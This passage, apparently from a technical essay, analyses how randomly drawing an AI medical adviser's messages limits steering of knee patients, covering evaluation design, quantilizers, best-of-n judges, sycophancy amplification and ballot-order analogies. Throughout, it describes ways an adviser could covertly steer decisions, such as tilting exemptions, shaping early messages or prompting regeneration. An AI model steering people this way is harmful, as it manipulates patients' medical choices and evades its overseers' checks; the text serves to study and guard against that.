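2. Single draw. The system draws one message from the admissible set, using the base distribution, with a fresh draw for each listener.
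3. Best-of-k by influence. The system draws k messages in the same way and sends the one that a predictor rates as most likely to lead to surgery.

The second share minus the first is the set effect, and the third minus the second is the selection effect. With the tilted set of twelve messages and a perfect predictor, the evaluator would find roughly these results:

| Group | Share choosing surgery | What the evaluator learns |
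|---|---|---|
| Balanced account | 50% | Reference point |
| Single draw | 58% | Set effect of 8 points |
| Best-of-4 | 65% | Selection effect of at least 7 points |
| Best-of-12 | 68% | Selection effect of at least 10 points |

Even best-of-12 falls slightly short of 11 points because the draws sometimes miss the most favourable message. A real predictor would fall further short because the evaluator would have to train it on other listeners' decisions. An adviser that has talked with a million patients may predict far better than an evaluator who has studied a few thousand. The result is therefore a lower bound on the selection effect.

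If the set is small, the evaluator could instead test each message on a separate group of listeners to see which is most persuasive. But if 20 equally persuasive messages were each tested on 1,000 listeners, luck alone would make the best one look about 3 points more persuasive than average. The evaluator should therefore use half the listeners to find the strongest message and the other half to measure its effect.

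Small differences between groups take a great many listeners to detect. For a choice between two options near 50%, the number needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / d²

where d is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no choice at 50%. For a 2-point difference, d is 0.02 and the answer is about 9,800 listeners per group, or 29,400 for all three. The 8-point set effect in the example would take only about 600 per group. A badly tilted set is thus fairly cheap to find, while a slight tilt is expensive.

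An evaluator would need fewer people if listeners rated how inclined they were towards surgery, from 0 to 100, before and after reading. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the standard errors imply that final ratings varied by about 15 points after adjusting for initial ones. With that spread, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 900 listeners per group. But a patient who moves from 60 to 62 will probably make the same decision, so a shift in ratings doesn't translate directly into a change in how many patients choose surgery. An evaluator could use ratings to screen many questions, then measure actual choices for the questions where ratings shift most.

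A hospital that wants to show its adviser is safe has a slightly harder task, because finding no difference in a small test proves little. To claim that steering is below 2 points, the hospital needs a margin of error narrow enough to rule out 2 points in either direction. If the true steering is zero, it needs about 10,700 listeners per group for an 80% chance of supporting that claim at the usual 5% error rate.

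Pooling questions makes those numbers easier to reach, but it can hide steering. If an adviser pushes knee patients 5 points towards surgery and back patients 5 points away from it, the average shift is zero. An evaluator who suspects that the hospital favours whichever option earns it more should count shifts towards that option as positive and shifts away from it as negative. To find other patterns, the evaluator needs enough listeners on at least some individual questions to measure those shifts separately.

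The balanced account is probably the weakest part of the design. Two panels could each write one in good faith, and if listeners chose surgery 3 points more often after one than after the other, a set effect of 2 points would mean little. Evaluators should commission at least two accounts and report the difference between them. They should also check whether people read to the end, but keep those who didn't in the analysis, because dropping them could make the groups less comparable. The selection effect is more reliable because it compares two groups that both read the adviser's messages, so it doesn't depend on the balanced account.

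Ethics limits how realistic the test can be, because an evaluator can't reasonably send real patients the message most likely to push them into surgery. Volunteers can imagine having a damaged knee and be told the purpose afterwards, but real patients may read more carefully. The Bayreuth experiment partly avoided this problem by paying participants according to their choices, but the average payment was under £5, so much less was at stake than in a decision about surgery.

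### Influence that nobody aims

A uniform draw from the balanced set of 20 messages has no set effect and no selection effect, but it still pushes each patient by 10 points on average, in one direction or the other. Does that push still count as manipulation?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discuss a similar case in *Nudge* (2008). A director of school cafeterias learns that the order of the dishes affects what children eat. She has to put the food in some order, and she could choose it at random. Thaler and Sunstein accept that this would be neutral in a sense, but object that children at some schools would then eat less healthily than children at others. They prefer that she arrange the food to make the children better off.

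The same objection applies to the knee adviser, since some patients will have an operation because of the random draw. The Bayreuth results show how much of an adviser's value this can remove when one option is better. The researchers chose at random which provider the neutral chatbot would promote. Averaged over both kinds of promotion, about 61% of participants chose the better provider, slightly fewer than with no advice. The model could nearly always find the right answer, but it did no good overall because the answer it argued for was picked at random. Where a fact settles the question, the filter should therefore exclude messages that recommend the wrong option, so that the draw is only among messages compatible with the facts.

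The cafeteria director's preferred option is harder to carry out in the knee patient's case. Most people agree on which school meals are healthy, and the director has no obvious reason to want children to eat badly. For the knee patient, though, the right treatment depends on how that patient weighs pain, time and risk, and the hospital may earn more from one treatment than another. Letting the adviser arrange its messages for the patient's benefit assumes that the adviser is trustworthy, and the random draw is supposed to remove the need for that assumption.

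Influence is "aimed" if a message's effect on the decision is part of the reason the listener received it. This doesn't require bad intentions. If an adviser was trained to raise satisfaction scores, and training favoured messages that kept patients away from surgery, its influence is aimed even if nobody at the hospital wanted that. The influence of a message drawn at random from a set that was fixed without regard to patients' choices is unaimed, however strongly it affects their decisions.

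On this view, an unaimed push is less like manipulation than like the influence of a neighbour who happens to have had the operation. It is also less worrying in practice, because the pushes from a balanced draw largely cancel across patients and stay the same size however clever the adviser becomes. Aimed influence can push thousands of patients the same way, and it grows as the adviser gets better at predicting people.

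The hospital knows that its messages push people, and anyone who knowingly leaves others' decisions to chance bears some responsibility for the results, even without preferring any of them. It is therefore fair to criticize the hospital for carelessness. The remedy is to narrow the balanced set, which makes the pushes smaller. A hospital that could do this safely and didn't would find it hard to justify the larger pushes to a patient.

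The people who built the set of admissible messages can also steer patients deliberately. If whoever wrote the filter excluded the eight physiotherapy messages to sell more operations, the resulting 8-point tilt is deliberate, and the random draw only makes it look impartial. If the same messages failed because research on physiotherapy is limited, the tilt is an honest mistake. Patients need it corrected in either case. The three-group test gives the same result for both, so an evaluator who wants to know the reason has to examine how the hospital chose the filter.

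## Measuring the loss of answer quality

A random draw prevents steering, but it sends many patients a worse message than the adviser could have sent. Messages are less clear and less useful on average, a few are very poor, and two patients who ask the same question can get quite different answers. A hospital can reduce these losses by letting a quality ranking influence the draw, but the ranking may bring back some of the steering.

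### What patients lose

Suppose clinicians rate the admissible messages out of 100, and the ratings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. About two-thirds of the ratings are then between 60 and 80. Drawing at random from only the top fraction q, rather than from all the messages, raises the average rating. The gain in standard deviations is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off, divided by q. For the top quarter, the cut-off is 0.67 standard deviations above the average, where the curve has a height of 0.318, so the gain is 0.318/0.25, or 1.27.

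| Rule, ranking by quality | Gain over a uniform draw, in standard deviations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 0 | 70 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 78 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.03 | 80 |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 83 |
| Best-of-12 | 1.63 | 86 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 88 |

Mild selection improves ratings the most relative to how much it can raise a message's probability. Drawing from the top half of messages instead of uniformly from all of them adds 8 rating points and at most doubles any message's probability. Drawing from the top tenth adds a little under 10 more points, but can make a message ten times as likely as under the uniform draw.

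Weak draws are even easier to prevent. A uniform draw gives about one patient in six a message rated below 60, and one in 44 a message rated below 50. Best-of-2 sends a message rated below 60 only when both candidates are below 60, which happens to about one patient in 40.

Real medical answers probably vary more than those in the bell-shaped example, where the expected score of the worst answer in ten would be about a fifth lower than that of a single answer. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), each model answered 60 clinical cases ten times. The worst answer's expected score was about a third lower for MedGPT, the steadiest model, and two-thirds lower for Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B. These were older models and their answers were unfiltered, but the result suggests that a hospital should look at its worst messages as well as the average.

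Consistency is harder to put on the same scale. If two patients with the same knee problem get independent draws from the 20 messages, the difference between their messages changes the chance of surgery by 13 percentage points on average. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, asked seven language models what share of their savings American households should hold in stocks. When the researchers sent the same prompt twice, the recommended share moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Drawing at random from a wide set of messages would therefore introduce an inconsistency that current advisers mostly don't have.

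An adviser's recommendations are less consistent when the client's answers are inconsistent. The same households had answered a question about their willingness to take risks twice, two years apart, and 41% of a larger group from the same survey had changed their answer. When Bakshi and colleagues changed only that answer in the prompt, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points. In a scripted test, one clarifying question cut the swing caused by a careless answer from 33.5 points to 1.9, but a patient has no similar way to correct the random choice of message. Narrowing the set of messages also reduces the variation between patients. With only the four messages closest to 0.50, two patients' messages differ by 2.5 points on average.

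### What selection buys when someone can check the answer

The gains in the table assume a ranking that is always right. Researchers can measure the gains from real rankings in programming and mathematics, where a test can establish which answers were correct.

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line jobs, and another model compared the attempts and chose one. This raised the success rate from 83.1% for a single attempt to 86.5%, while always choosing the best attempt would have given 92.1%. Choosing among three candidates from different models raised success at fixing software bugs from 76.1% to 78.2%, out of a possible 84.4%. On tasks involving simulated patient records, choosing among five candidates raised success from 70.2% to 73.3%. In the two cases where the maximum is known, selection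 achieved between a quarter and two-fifths of the possible gain. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a better result, about 70% of the possible gain, from choosing among three candidates on a sample of difficult web searches.

On many tasks the candidates all succeed or all fail, so drawing one uniformly at random loses no accuracy. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, examined five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. All five succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so selection mattered only on the other 36. Their judge, which ran checks on the finished work rather than only reading a record of it, chose a successful attempt on 30 of those.

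Extra candidates also stop helping quite early. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) derives a formula for a judge that accepts or rejects each candidate. If a share p of candidates are correct and the judge is right about each with probability a, success with many candidates approaches

pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

When p is 70% and a is 80%, the success rate approaches 90% as the number of candidates grows, and four candidates give 89%. If the judge is right half the time, the success rate stays at 70% for any number of candidates.

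A judge with systematic errors can make matters worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) generated up to 512 answers per question with a small language model and chose among them with a general-purpose scoring model. The scoring model sometimes gave higher scores to long, methodical answers that were wrong. The table shows their results alongside those from *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), on phone tasks, and *AgentV-RL* (2026), which compares many judges on the same candidates.

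| Task and judge | Success with fewer candidates | Success with more candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Phone tasks, judge with a checklist for each task | 64.6% with 4 | 65.5% with 8 |
| Competition mathematics, judge that can run code | 73.8% with 32 | 79.0% with 128 |
| Competition mathematics, weakest judge | 36.0% with 32 | 31.0% with 128 |
| School mathematics, general scoring model | 79.3% at its peak | 71.5% with 512 |
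| Hard reasoning puzzles, general scoring model | 17.3% at its peak | 1.7% with 512 |

On the phone tasks, a random pick from the eight candidates succeeded about 52% of the time. Four candidates gave nearly all of the benefit, since doubling them to eight solved one more task out of 113.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the declines by comparing the scores of right and wrong answers. Right answers usually score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are often more spread out, so the very highest score in a large pool tends to belong to a wrong answer. If both sets of scores are normal, the turning point is at roughly

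n = exp(d² / 2s²),

where d is the difference between the averages and s is the difference between the standard deviations. With d = 1 and s = 0.5, selection starts to fail at about 7 candidates. With s = 0.25, it takes about 3,000. A designer who has only a rough idea of how the scores vary therefore can't calculate a safe number in advance, and has to find it by testing.

### Why advice is harder to rank

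No test can establish which message about a knee was the right one to send. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best-of-Evidence* that people can often check a single claim when they cannot reliably score the whole answer. For each of thousands of questions about medical images, they sampled 16 answers and chose among them by checking individual claims. This improved accuracy by only 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points over taking the most common answer. In over half of the failures on the hardest set of questions, none of the 16 answers was correct, so no selection rule could have helped.

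AI judges also disagree about which advice is good. In *WHBench* (2026), two models labelled answers to questions about women's health as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and gave the same label only 51.6% of the time. They agreed fairly well on whether an answer followed instructions, but much less on its communication or its handling of uncertainty. But they ranked the models that wrote the answers very similarly (a correlation of 0.92). Such judges could therefore help a hospital choose between two advisers, but they are much less useful for choosing between individual messages.

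Some of the errors AI judges make are systematic. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that standard AI judges underrated expert human writing relative to fluent text written by models. A judge that checks only correctness doesn't solve the problem, since *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training against one did little to improve the quality of open-ended answers.

Randomizing advice therefore loses less quality than the normal-distribution figures suggest. If a score has a correlation of 0.4 with true quality, best-of-12 gains 0.65 standard deviations instead of 1.63. A hospital that draws at random gives up only what its own score could have achieved, so it loses more if the score is good. Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, built and tested criteria for each task in two benchmarks of open-ended work, such as drafting reports from several files. On about four-fifths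 of the pairs of results they compared, the criteria did not reverse the order given by the benchmarks' own graders. When an AI agent used the criteria to revise its work, the share of tasks on which it succeeded in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the other. Revision contributed to those gains, so they don't show how much selection alone would add.

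### The trade-off between quality and steering

Ranking by quality brings steering back if the better messages tend to favour one option. Take a draw from the top quarter, whose average quality is 1.27 standard deviations above that of a uniform draw. If quality has a correlation of 0.5 with influence, meaning here the chance of surgery that a message leads to, then a message that is one standard deviation better than average is typically half a standard deviation more favourable to surgery. For the 20 knee messages, the standard deviation of influence is 0.115. The draw therefore moves patients by 0.5 × 1.27 × 0.115, or about 7 points, which means 73 extra operations per 1,000 patients. In general:

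steering = correlation × selection gain × spread of influence

| Rule, ranking by quality | Steering if the correlation is 0.2 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1.8 points | 4.6 points | 7.4 points |
| Top quarter | 2.9 points | 7.3 points | 11.7 points |
| Best-of-12 | 3.8 points | 9.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Top tenth | 4.0 points | 10.1 points | 16.2 points |

The formula also gives the largest selection gain that a limit on steering allows. If a hospital will accept 2 points of steering and finds a correlation of 0.5, the selection gain can be at most about 0.35. The hospital can then drop the worst fifth of its messages, which raises the average rating from 70 to 73.5.

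The amount of steering depends on how strongly influence correlates with the score used to rank messages. Random errors in the score reduce both the steering and the quality gain. But if the errors favour persuasive messages, the hospital can get most of the steering shown in the table and little of the quality gain.

The calculation assumes that influence rises linearly with quality. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a version for best-of-n without this assumption. The shift in any trait's average equals n times the covariance between that trait and u^(n−1), where u is again a message's position in the ranking. Traits that are more common near the top of the ranking than elsewhere therefore become more common in the messages sent, even if nobody meant the score to measure them.

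They studied agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. An adviser's quality score could likewise be higher for different treatments depending on the condition, so the hospital needs to measure the correlation for each question.

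Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing the trait, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the score of every answer that has it. An adviser's designers could do something similar by subtracting from each message's quality score the part that its influence predicts. With a correlation of 0.5 between quality and influence, a draw from the top quarter would then gain 1.10 standard deviations of quality instead of 1.27, with no steering on average. The loss of quality is small, but the correction requires a trustworthy estimate of each message's influence, and a main reason to draw at random was to avoid needing one. Shapira and colleagues warn that a detector of agreement would be noisy, because people often convey a stance through framing, and that a system optimized against it may learn to exploit its mistakes.

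### When a good message may influence the patient

Quality and influence could well be highly correlated, because much of what makes advice good also makes it persuasive. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) lists factual evidence as one of the things that make a message persuasive. The number of fact-checkable claims also mattered in the experiment that limited AI persuaders' output. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that persuasive styles substantially change a text's length, and that limiting the length can make the text less persuasive. A score that rewards thorough, well-evidenced answers will therefore tend to reward persuasive ones.

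Even if good messages are more persuasive than poor ones, the average need not shift, because the good messages may push equally hard in both directions. In an extreme case, the four best knee messages might be those at 0.31, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.69. They average 0.50, so there is no overall steering, but the average push on a patient is 18 points instead of 10. The average moves away from 0.50 when one option has more of the good messages, perhaps because surgery has larger trials or is easier to explain.

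Better evidence should move patients, as a clinician might point out. The reference point already allows for this, since a full and balanced account would include the same evidence. Suppose the admissible messages average 0.44 because most of them explain the benefits of surgery badly, and the reference point is 0.50. A quality ranking that moved patients 6 points towards surgery would then correct a set effect. If the set already averaged 0.50, the same 6-point shift would be steering, even if every message were clear and accurate.

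The hospital can keep more of the legitimate influence if it measures a message's quality by testing whether readers can afterwards answer factual questions about both treatments, instead of asking clinicians how good the message is. A message that explains surgery very well and physiotherapy poorly would get a middling score, which should lower the correlation. Some correlation will remain, because a reader can understand both options and still respond to the order or tone in which the message presents them.

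### Cheaper ways to randomize

The hospital can keep the content that every patient needs the same in all messages and randomize only the rest. Clinicians would write one paragraph giving the main benefits and risks of both treatments, and a random draw would determine which treatment comes first, which examples appear and which minor facts to add. If this halves the variation in quality between messages, the gap between a uniform draw and best-of-12 falls from 16 rating points to 8. If it also halves the spread of influence, a draw from the top quarter steers decisions by under 4 points instead of 7.

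Several small draws are better than one large one. If the random part of a message has four slots, each filled independently from its own list of passages, opposing pushes partly cancel within each message. When each slot has a quarter of the influence of a whole message drawn at once, and the effects add up, the spread of the total effect falls by half. The filter still has to check the assembled message, because two accurate passages can mislead when they appear together.

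Whoever writes the fixed paragraph gains the power to steer decisions that the random draw took from the adviser. A paragraph that raises the share of patients choosing surgery by 3 percentage points causes 30 extra operations per 1,000 patients, and the random part of the message does not offset them. The adviser should therefore not write the paragraph or decide which facts it must include. Since every patient with that question reads the same paragraph, it is practical for the hospital to test it properly.

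Another option is to raise the quality floor, so that the draw excludes the worst messages but treats the rest equally. Dropping the bottom tenth raises the average rating by 2 points, and dropping the bottom quarter raises it by 4. A floor works best when most messages are good and a few are terrible. If 18 of the 20 messages are rated 80 and two are rated 20, a uniform draw averages 74. Removing those two raises the average to 80, the highest any ranking could achieve.

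However, a floor excludes messages by their scores, which can itself steer the decision. With a correlation of 0.5, a floor that removes the bottom quarter of the knee messages steers by about 2.4 points. If the adviser does the scoring and fails the five messages least favourable to surgery, the steering is 5 points. The adviser has less room to do this when reviewers set the floor in advance and give written reasons for each rejection than when it removes a percentage of messages based on its own scores.

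The hospital can also skip the draw when one answer is plainly right. A patient with a hot, swollen knee and a fever may have an infected joint and needs to be told to get urgent care, not given one of 20 comparisons of treatments. Randomizing the wording of that warning could only make it less clear.

If the adviser decides which cases are plain, it can steer decisions by exempting patients from the draw and sending them the message at 0.69. Each 10% of patients it exempts this way adds 19 operations per 1,000 patients. Clinicians should therefore write the list of exemptions beforehand, and software outside the adviser should apply it. The adviser may still influence who is exempted by how it summarizes a patient's symptoms, so the hospital should record every exemption and have clinicians check a sample against what the patients originally wrote.

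## Repeated draws in long conversations and across many listeners

The limits derived so far apply to a patient who reads one message. Most patients ask follow-up questions, and the adviser draws a new message for each reply. If a ranking influences those draws, the guarantee weakens with every turn, and it can fail entirely if the patient can ask for another answer. Across many patients, random pushes in opposite directions cancel, but any bias in the admissible set remains.

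### How the bound grows with each turn

The quantilizer's cap of 1/q applies to each message separately. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of its messages, so after T turns a particular conversation can be up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base distribution. To keep this factor at or below C, the designers need a q of at least C^(−1/T) at each turn.

| Turns | Largest factor if q = 0.5 at each turn | q needed to hold the conversation to a factor of 4 |
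|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.87 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.93 |

At q = 0.87, the ranking has very little effect. Out of 20 messages, it excludes the two worst and makes the third worst less likely. Clinicians' ratings average 72.4, compared with 70 under a plain draw and 83 for an adviser that answers a single question under the same cap of 4.

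The factor of 1,024 applies only to harms that come from a combination of messages. If the harm of a conversation is instead the sum of the harm each message does separately, and earlier messages don't affect which ones the adviser can send later, the bound is much smaller. At q = 0.5, the expected harm of each turn at most doubles, so the conversation's total expected harm at most doubles, however long it lasts.

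But true statements often mislead in combination, and the pair about abandoned exercises and later surgery could do so even five replies apart. If one base conversation in 10,000 contains a seriously misleading combination, and every message in those conversations ranks in the top half at its turn, ten turns at q = 0.5 would raise the rate to about one in ten. When MIRI announced quantilizers, it warned that the ordinary kind behave poorly in repeated games.

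### Limiting the whole conversation at once

Drawing once from the top quarter of whole conversations would be more efficient. The cap would then be 4 for any number of turns. If ratings vary independently from turn to turn, the average message in a ten-turn conversation would be rated 74 instead of 72.4, because a good conversation can include a mediocre message if the others make up for it.

The patient writes half of the conversation, so the hospital would have to draw a plan that covers every reply the patient might give. Even if there were only five kinds of reply, a plan for ten turns would contain about 2.4 million messages, and reviewers would have to check that many for every plan in the draw.

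Carey faced the same problem with simulated robots and games, and treated each whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, as a single action. Listing every policy is impossible, so Carey used recordings of people doing the tasks, between 380 and 3,835 per task. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the recordings with the highest total scores. A hospital could do this with transcripts of clinicians talking to patients. But the trained network would still choose one message at a time, and small imitation errors could take a conversation outside the cap. Some transcripts would also score well only because the patient was calm and asked clear questions.

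In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions made in steps. At each step the system picks an action, and the current state and that action together determine the probabilities of the next state. For the knee adviser, the state might be the list of facts the patient has heard so far, and the action would be the next message.

The method starts from a trusted reference policy, such as an unranked draw at every turn. It compares the share of time that conversations spend in each state under the reference policy and under a proposed new one. The largest ratio between those shares takes the place of 1/q. The best policy is the one that maximizes

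average score − η × largest ratio

where η is a price that the designers set for departing from the reference. If reference conversations spend 1% of their time in states where the patient has heard only the case for surgery, a policy with a largest ratio of 4 spends at most 4% of its time there. This limit does not grow with each turn.

Kosoy proved that a computer can find an exact solution in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Under that assumption, the policy needs only the current state, so the adviser would not have to track the earlier conversation.

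The size of the problem is still an obstacle for an adviser. With 20 messages to choose from at each of ten turns, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences, before counting the patient's replies. Recording only which of 12 facts the patient has heard cuts this to 4,096 states but ignores order and wording, through which the models in the JANUS benchmark did most of their slanting. The calculation also requires the probability of each reply to each message, the kind of forecast that the random draw was meant to make unnecessary.

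The LessWrong reference entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and this still seems right for long conversations. A simpler option is to ignore the ranking by setting q to 1, which keeps the factor at 1 for any number of turns. The hospital could also use its whole allowance on the most important reply, perhaps the first full comparison of the treatments, by setting q to 0.25 for that reply and ignoring the ranking for all the others.

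### Early messages shape the later sets

An adviser that controls even one early message can still steer a patient through later unranked draws, because which messages pass the filter depends on the conversation so far. A reply must be relevant to the patient's latest question and can omit facts the patient already knows, and both tests depend on what the adviser said earlier.

Suppose an opening message about surgery leads patients to ask more about surgery, and the relevance test then admits only the twelve messages most favourable to it. After an opening about physiotherapy, the test admits only the twelve least favourable. For simplicity, assume that only the second message affects the decision. If a fair draw chooses the opening, half the patients get each one, and the average chance of surgery is 0.50. If the adviser writes its own opening, perhaps because the designers saw no need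 to randomize a greeting, it can open with surgery for every patient and raise the average to 0.58. This adds 80 operations per 1,000 patients, even though the second message is always drawn fairly.

The designers could require balance over the whole conversation, so that after an opening message about surgery, the filter allows only a message about physiotherapy. This works if patients give equal weight to everything they read. If they give more weight to the last message, an adviser steering patients toward surgery will open with physiotherapy so that surgery comes last.

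It is safer to put every message through the draw, including greetings and clarifying questions. A question such as "How would you feel about three months of exercises?" can push a patient towards surgery even though it contains no claim to fact-check. The evaluator should also have volunteers hold full conversations with the adviser and compare their decisions with those of people who read the balanced account. Testing each turn separately could miss steering over the whole conversation, because each draw would look fair given the set it came from.

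### Patients who ask again

Many chatbots have a button that produces a new answer to the same question. A patient who presses it until an answer pleases them is running best-of-n and judging the answers themselves. If a patient who hopes for surgery reads four of the knee messages and acts on the most favourable, the average chance of surgery is 0.62. If the patient instead keeps pressing until one of the five most favourable messages appears, the result is exactly a quantilizer with q = 0.25. This takes four draws on average, and the average chance of surgery is 0.65.

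This is less objectionable than steering by the adviser, since the patient does the choosing and has seen the answers they rejected. Reading several messages can even help, because a patient who reads four draws and weights them equally typically ends up about 5 points from the reference point instead of 10. But stopping at the first welcome answer lets patients confirm what they already wanted and makes the confirmation look like independent advice.

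The adviser can also encourage people to press the button. Suppose it makes the ten messages that favour physiotherapy dull but accurate, and half of the patients who receive one of them ask for a single replacement. If each patient acts on the last message they read, the average chance of surgery rises from 0.50 to 0.525, which means 25 extra operations per 1,000 patients.

The hospital can prevent repeated draws by fixing the random number generator's seed for each question, so that asking again returns the same message. The seed should also depend on the patient, because otherwise everyone with the same question gets the same message and the messages' influences no longer cancel out across patients. Patients could still get a new draw by rewording the question, unless the hospital groups similar questions under one seed, and whoever does the grouping could then decide which patients get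 another draw. A fixed seed also doesn't help a patient who didn't understand the first message. The adviser could explain that message in plainer words, but the explanation would need to pass the filter too.

A better rule might be to allow one more message and draw it from those that lean the other way. If the first message leaned towards surgery, the second would come from the ten that lean towards physiotherapy. A patient who weighed the two equally would typically end up about 3 points from the reference point, compared with 7 after two independent draws. Reviewers would only need to label which way each message leans.

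### Luck and tilt across many patients

With independent draws from a balanced set, the typical deviation in the expected number of operations grows only as the square root of the number of patients, while the effect of a tilted set grows in proportion to the number of patients.

| Patients | Typical deviation due to the luck of the draw | Extra operations from a set tilted by 8 points |
|---|---|---|
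| 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 36 | 8,000 |

A small clinic could therefore reasonably worry about both. For an adviser with a hundred thousand patients, nearly all the steering left in the total comes from the set effect, which more random draws will not reduce. Each patient is still pushed by about 10 points, whatever the total.

### What rotating names on a ballot achieves

Election officials face a similar problem because they have to print candidates' names in some order, and the first name tends to gain votes. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* describes how California stopped listing incumbents first in 1975 and began ordering names by a randomly drawn alphabet. For statewide offices, that alphabet sets the order in the first of 80 assembly districts, and in each following district the top name moves to the bottom.

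Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this lottery to measure how being listed first on the ballot affects a candidate's vote. They studied 473 candidates in statewide elections from 1978 to 2002 and compared first place with all the other positions.

| Candidates | Average gain in general elections | Average gain in primaries |
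|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Republican | −0.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Libertarian | 0.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Nonpartisan | 2.0 points | 3.4 points |

In general elections, the estimated advantage for the two major parties is indistinguishable from zero, although an advantage of about a point would also fit the data. Ho and Imai suggest that position matters most when party labels can't guide voters, because reading about each candidate takes effort. In 7 of the 59 primaries they examined, the advantage may have exceeded the winning margin.

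Rotation divides the advantage of being listed first evenly among the candidates. In a primary with five candidates, each is listed first in 16 of the 80 districts. If first place is worth 2 percentage points and the districts cast similar numbers of votes, each candidate gains about 0.4 points statewide. With a fixed order, one candidate would gain 2 points in every district. The Center for Civic Design (2025), which advises election officials, cites a 1998 study of New York City in which first place was worth more than the margin of victory. The data suggested that ballot position would have decided the result without rotation.

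Florida does not rotate the names, because state law gives the top position to the party that won the last governor's race (Soule, 2026, *Why are Republicans listed first on Florida's ballots?*). Any advantage goes to the same party on every ballot, much as an adviser that always picks its favourite message pushes every patient the same way. The California results suggest the advantage is small in well-known contests between the two major parties, but it could still matter in a very close one.

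Randomizing once for a whole race is fairer than Florida's rule, since every candidate has a fair chance of being listed first, but one candidate still gets the whole advantage. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (*Alphabet Soup*, 2025) studied 29,076 local elections in California, where the random alphabet sets a single order for each contest. Being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning. A hospital that used one seed for everyone with the same question would create the same problem.

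Giving candidates equal turns at being listed first may not benefit them equally either. Among candidates who were not already in office, Freeder and colleagues found that non-white candidates gained 1.9 points from being listed first and white candidates gained 1.2. Likewise, giving the knee messages equal probabilities doesn't ensure that they influence decisions equally in both directions.

Rotating ballot order by district can also mislead people who measure the effect of order. One study of the 2000 presidential election in California estimated that George W. Bush gained more than 9 points from being listed first instead of last, and the Center for Civic Design still cites a figure of 10. When Ho and Imai reanalysed the data, they found that the districts where Bush was listed first had more registered Republicans. Being listed first gained him about 1 point compared with all other positions,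 which could easily have been chance. A hospital that rotated messages by clinic could make the same mistake if one clinic had older patients, so it should assign messages patient by patient.

It could still match the exact balance of rotation by shuffling the 20 messages, giving one to each of the next 20 patients, and shuffling again. Each message would then reach exactly 50 patients in every 1,000, so chance differences in how often each message is drawn would no longer affect the expected total. Staff and the adviser must not see the order, because anyone who knew which message came next could choose which patient received it.

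Rotating the order of names on a ballot does not change which candidates appear or how the ballot describes them, just as a random draw does not change what is in the admissible set. Some voters still choose a name because it came first. This matters less in an election, because the votes are added together and opposite pushes cancel in the result. But patients each live with their own decision, so if one patient has an operation they would not otherwise have chosen, another patient going without one does not make up for it.

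## Making the random draw credible to the listener

Suppose a patient reads that most people are in less pain a year after surgery. The patient should treat this as stronger evidence for surgery if the sentence was drawn at random than if the adviser chose it from fifty true sentences as the most favourable to surgery, because a long enough search will turn up something favourable whatever the facts are. A random draw therefore makes a message more informative only if patients have good reason to believe that the draw took place.

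### How listeners discount a chosen message

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a game with 414 students. The letter A appeared on 45% of the balls in a red urn and 10% of those in a yellow urn. A sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show one of those balls to a receiver, who then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher, but they could not fake a ball.

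If the sender has only one ball and it is an A, the probability of a red urn is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82, which was also receivers' average estimate. If the sender has 50 balls, even a yellow urn yields at least one A more than 99% of the time. An A from a sender who always shows the best ball is then almost no evidence of a red urn, and the right estimate is about 0.50. Receivers lowered theirs only to 0.64.

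Part of that gap was reasonable, because some senders did not always show their best balls. When senders could show three balls out of 10 or 50, between 9% and 17% of them showed their best balls if the urn was red but often showed poor ones if it was yellow, which cost them money. Even allowing for this, receivers trusted selected evidence too much.

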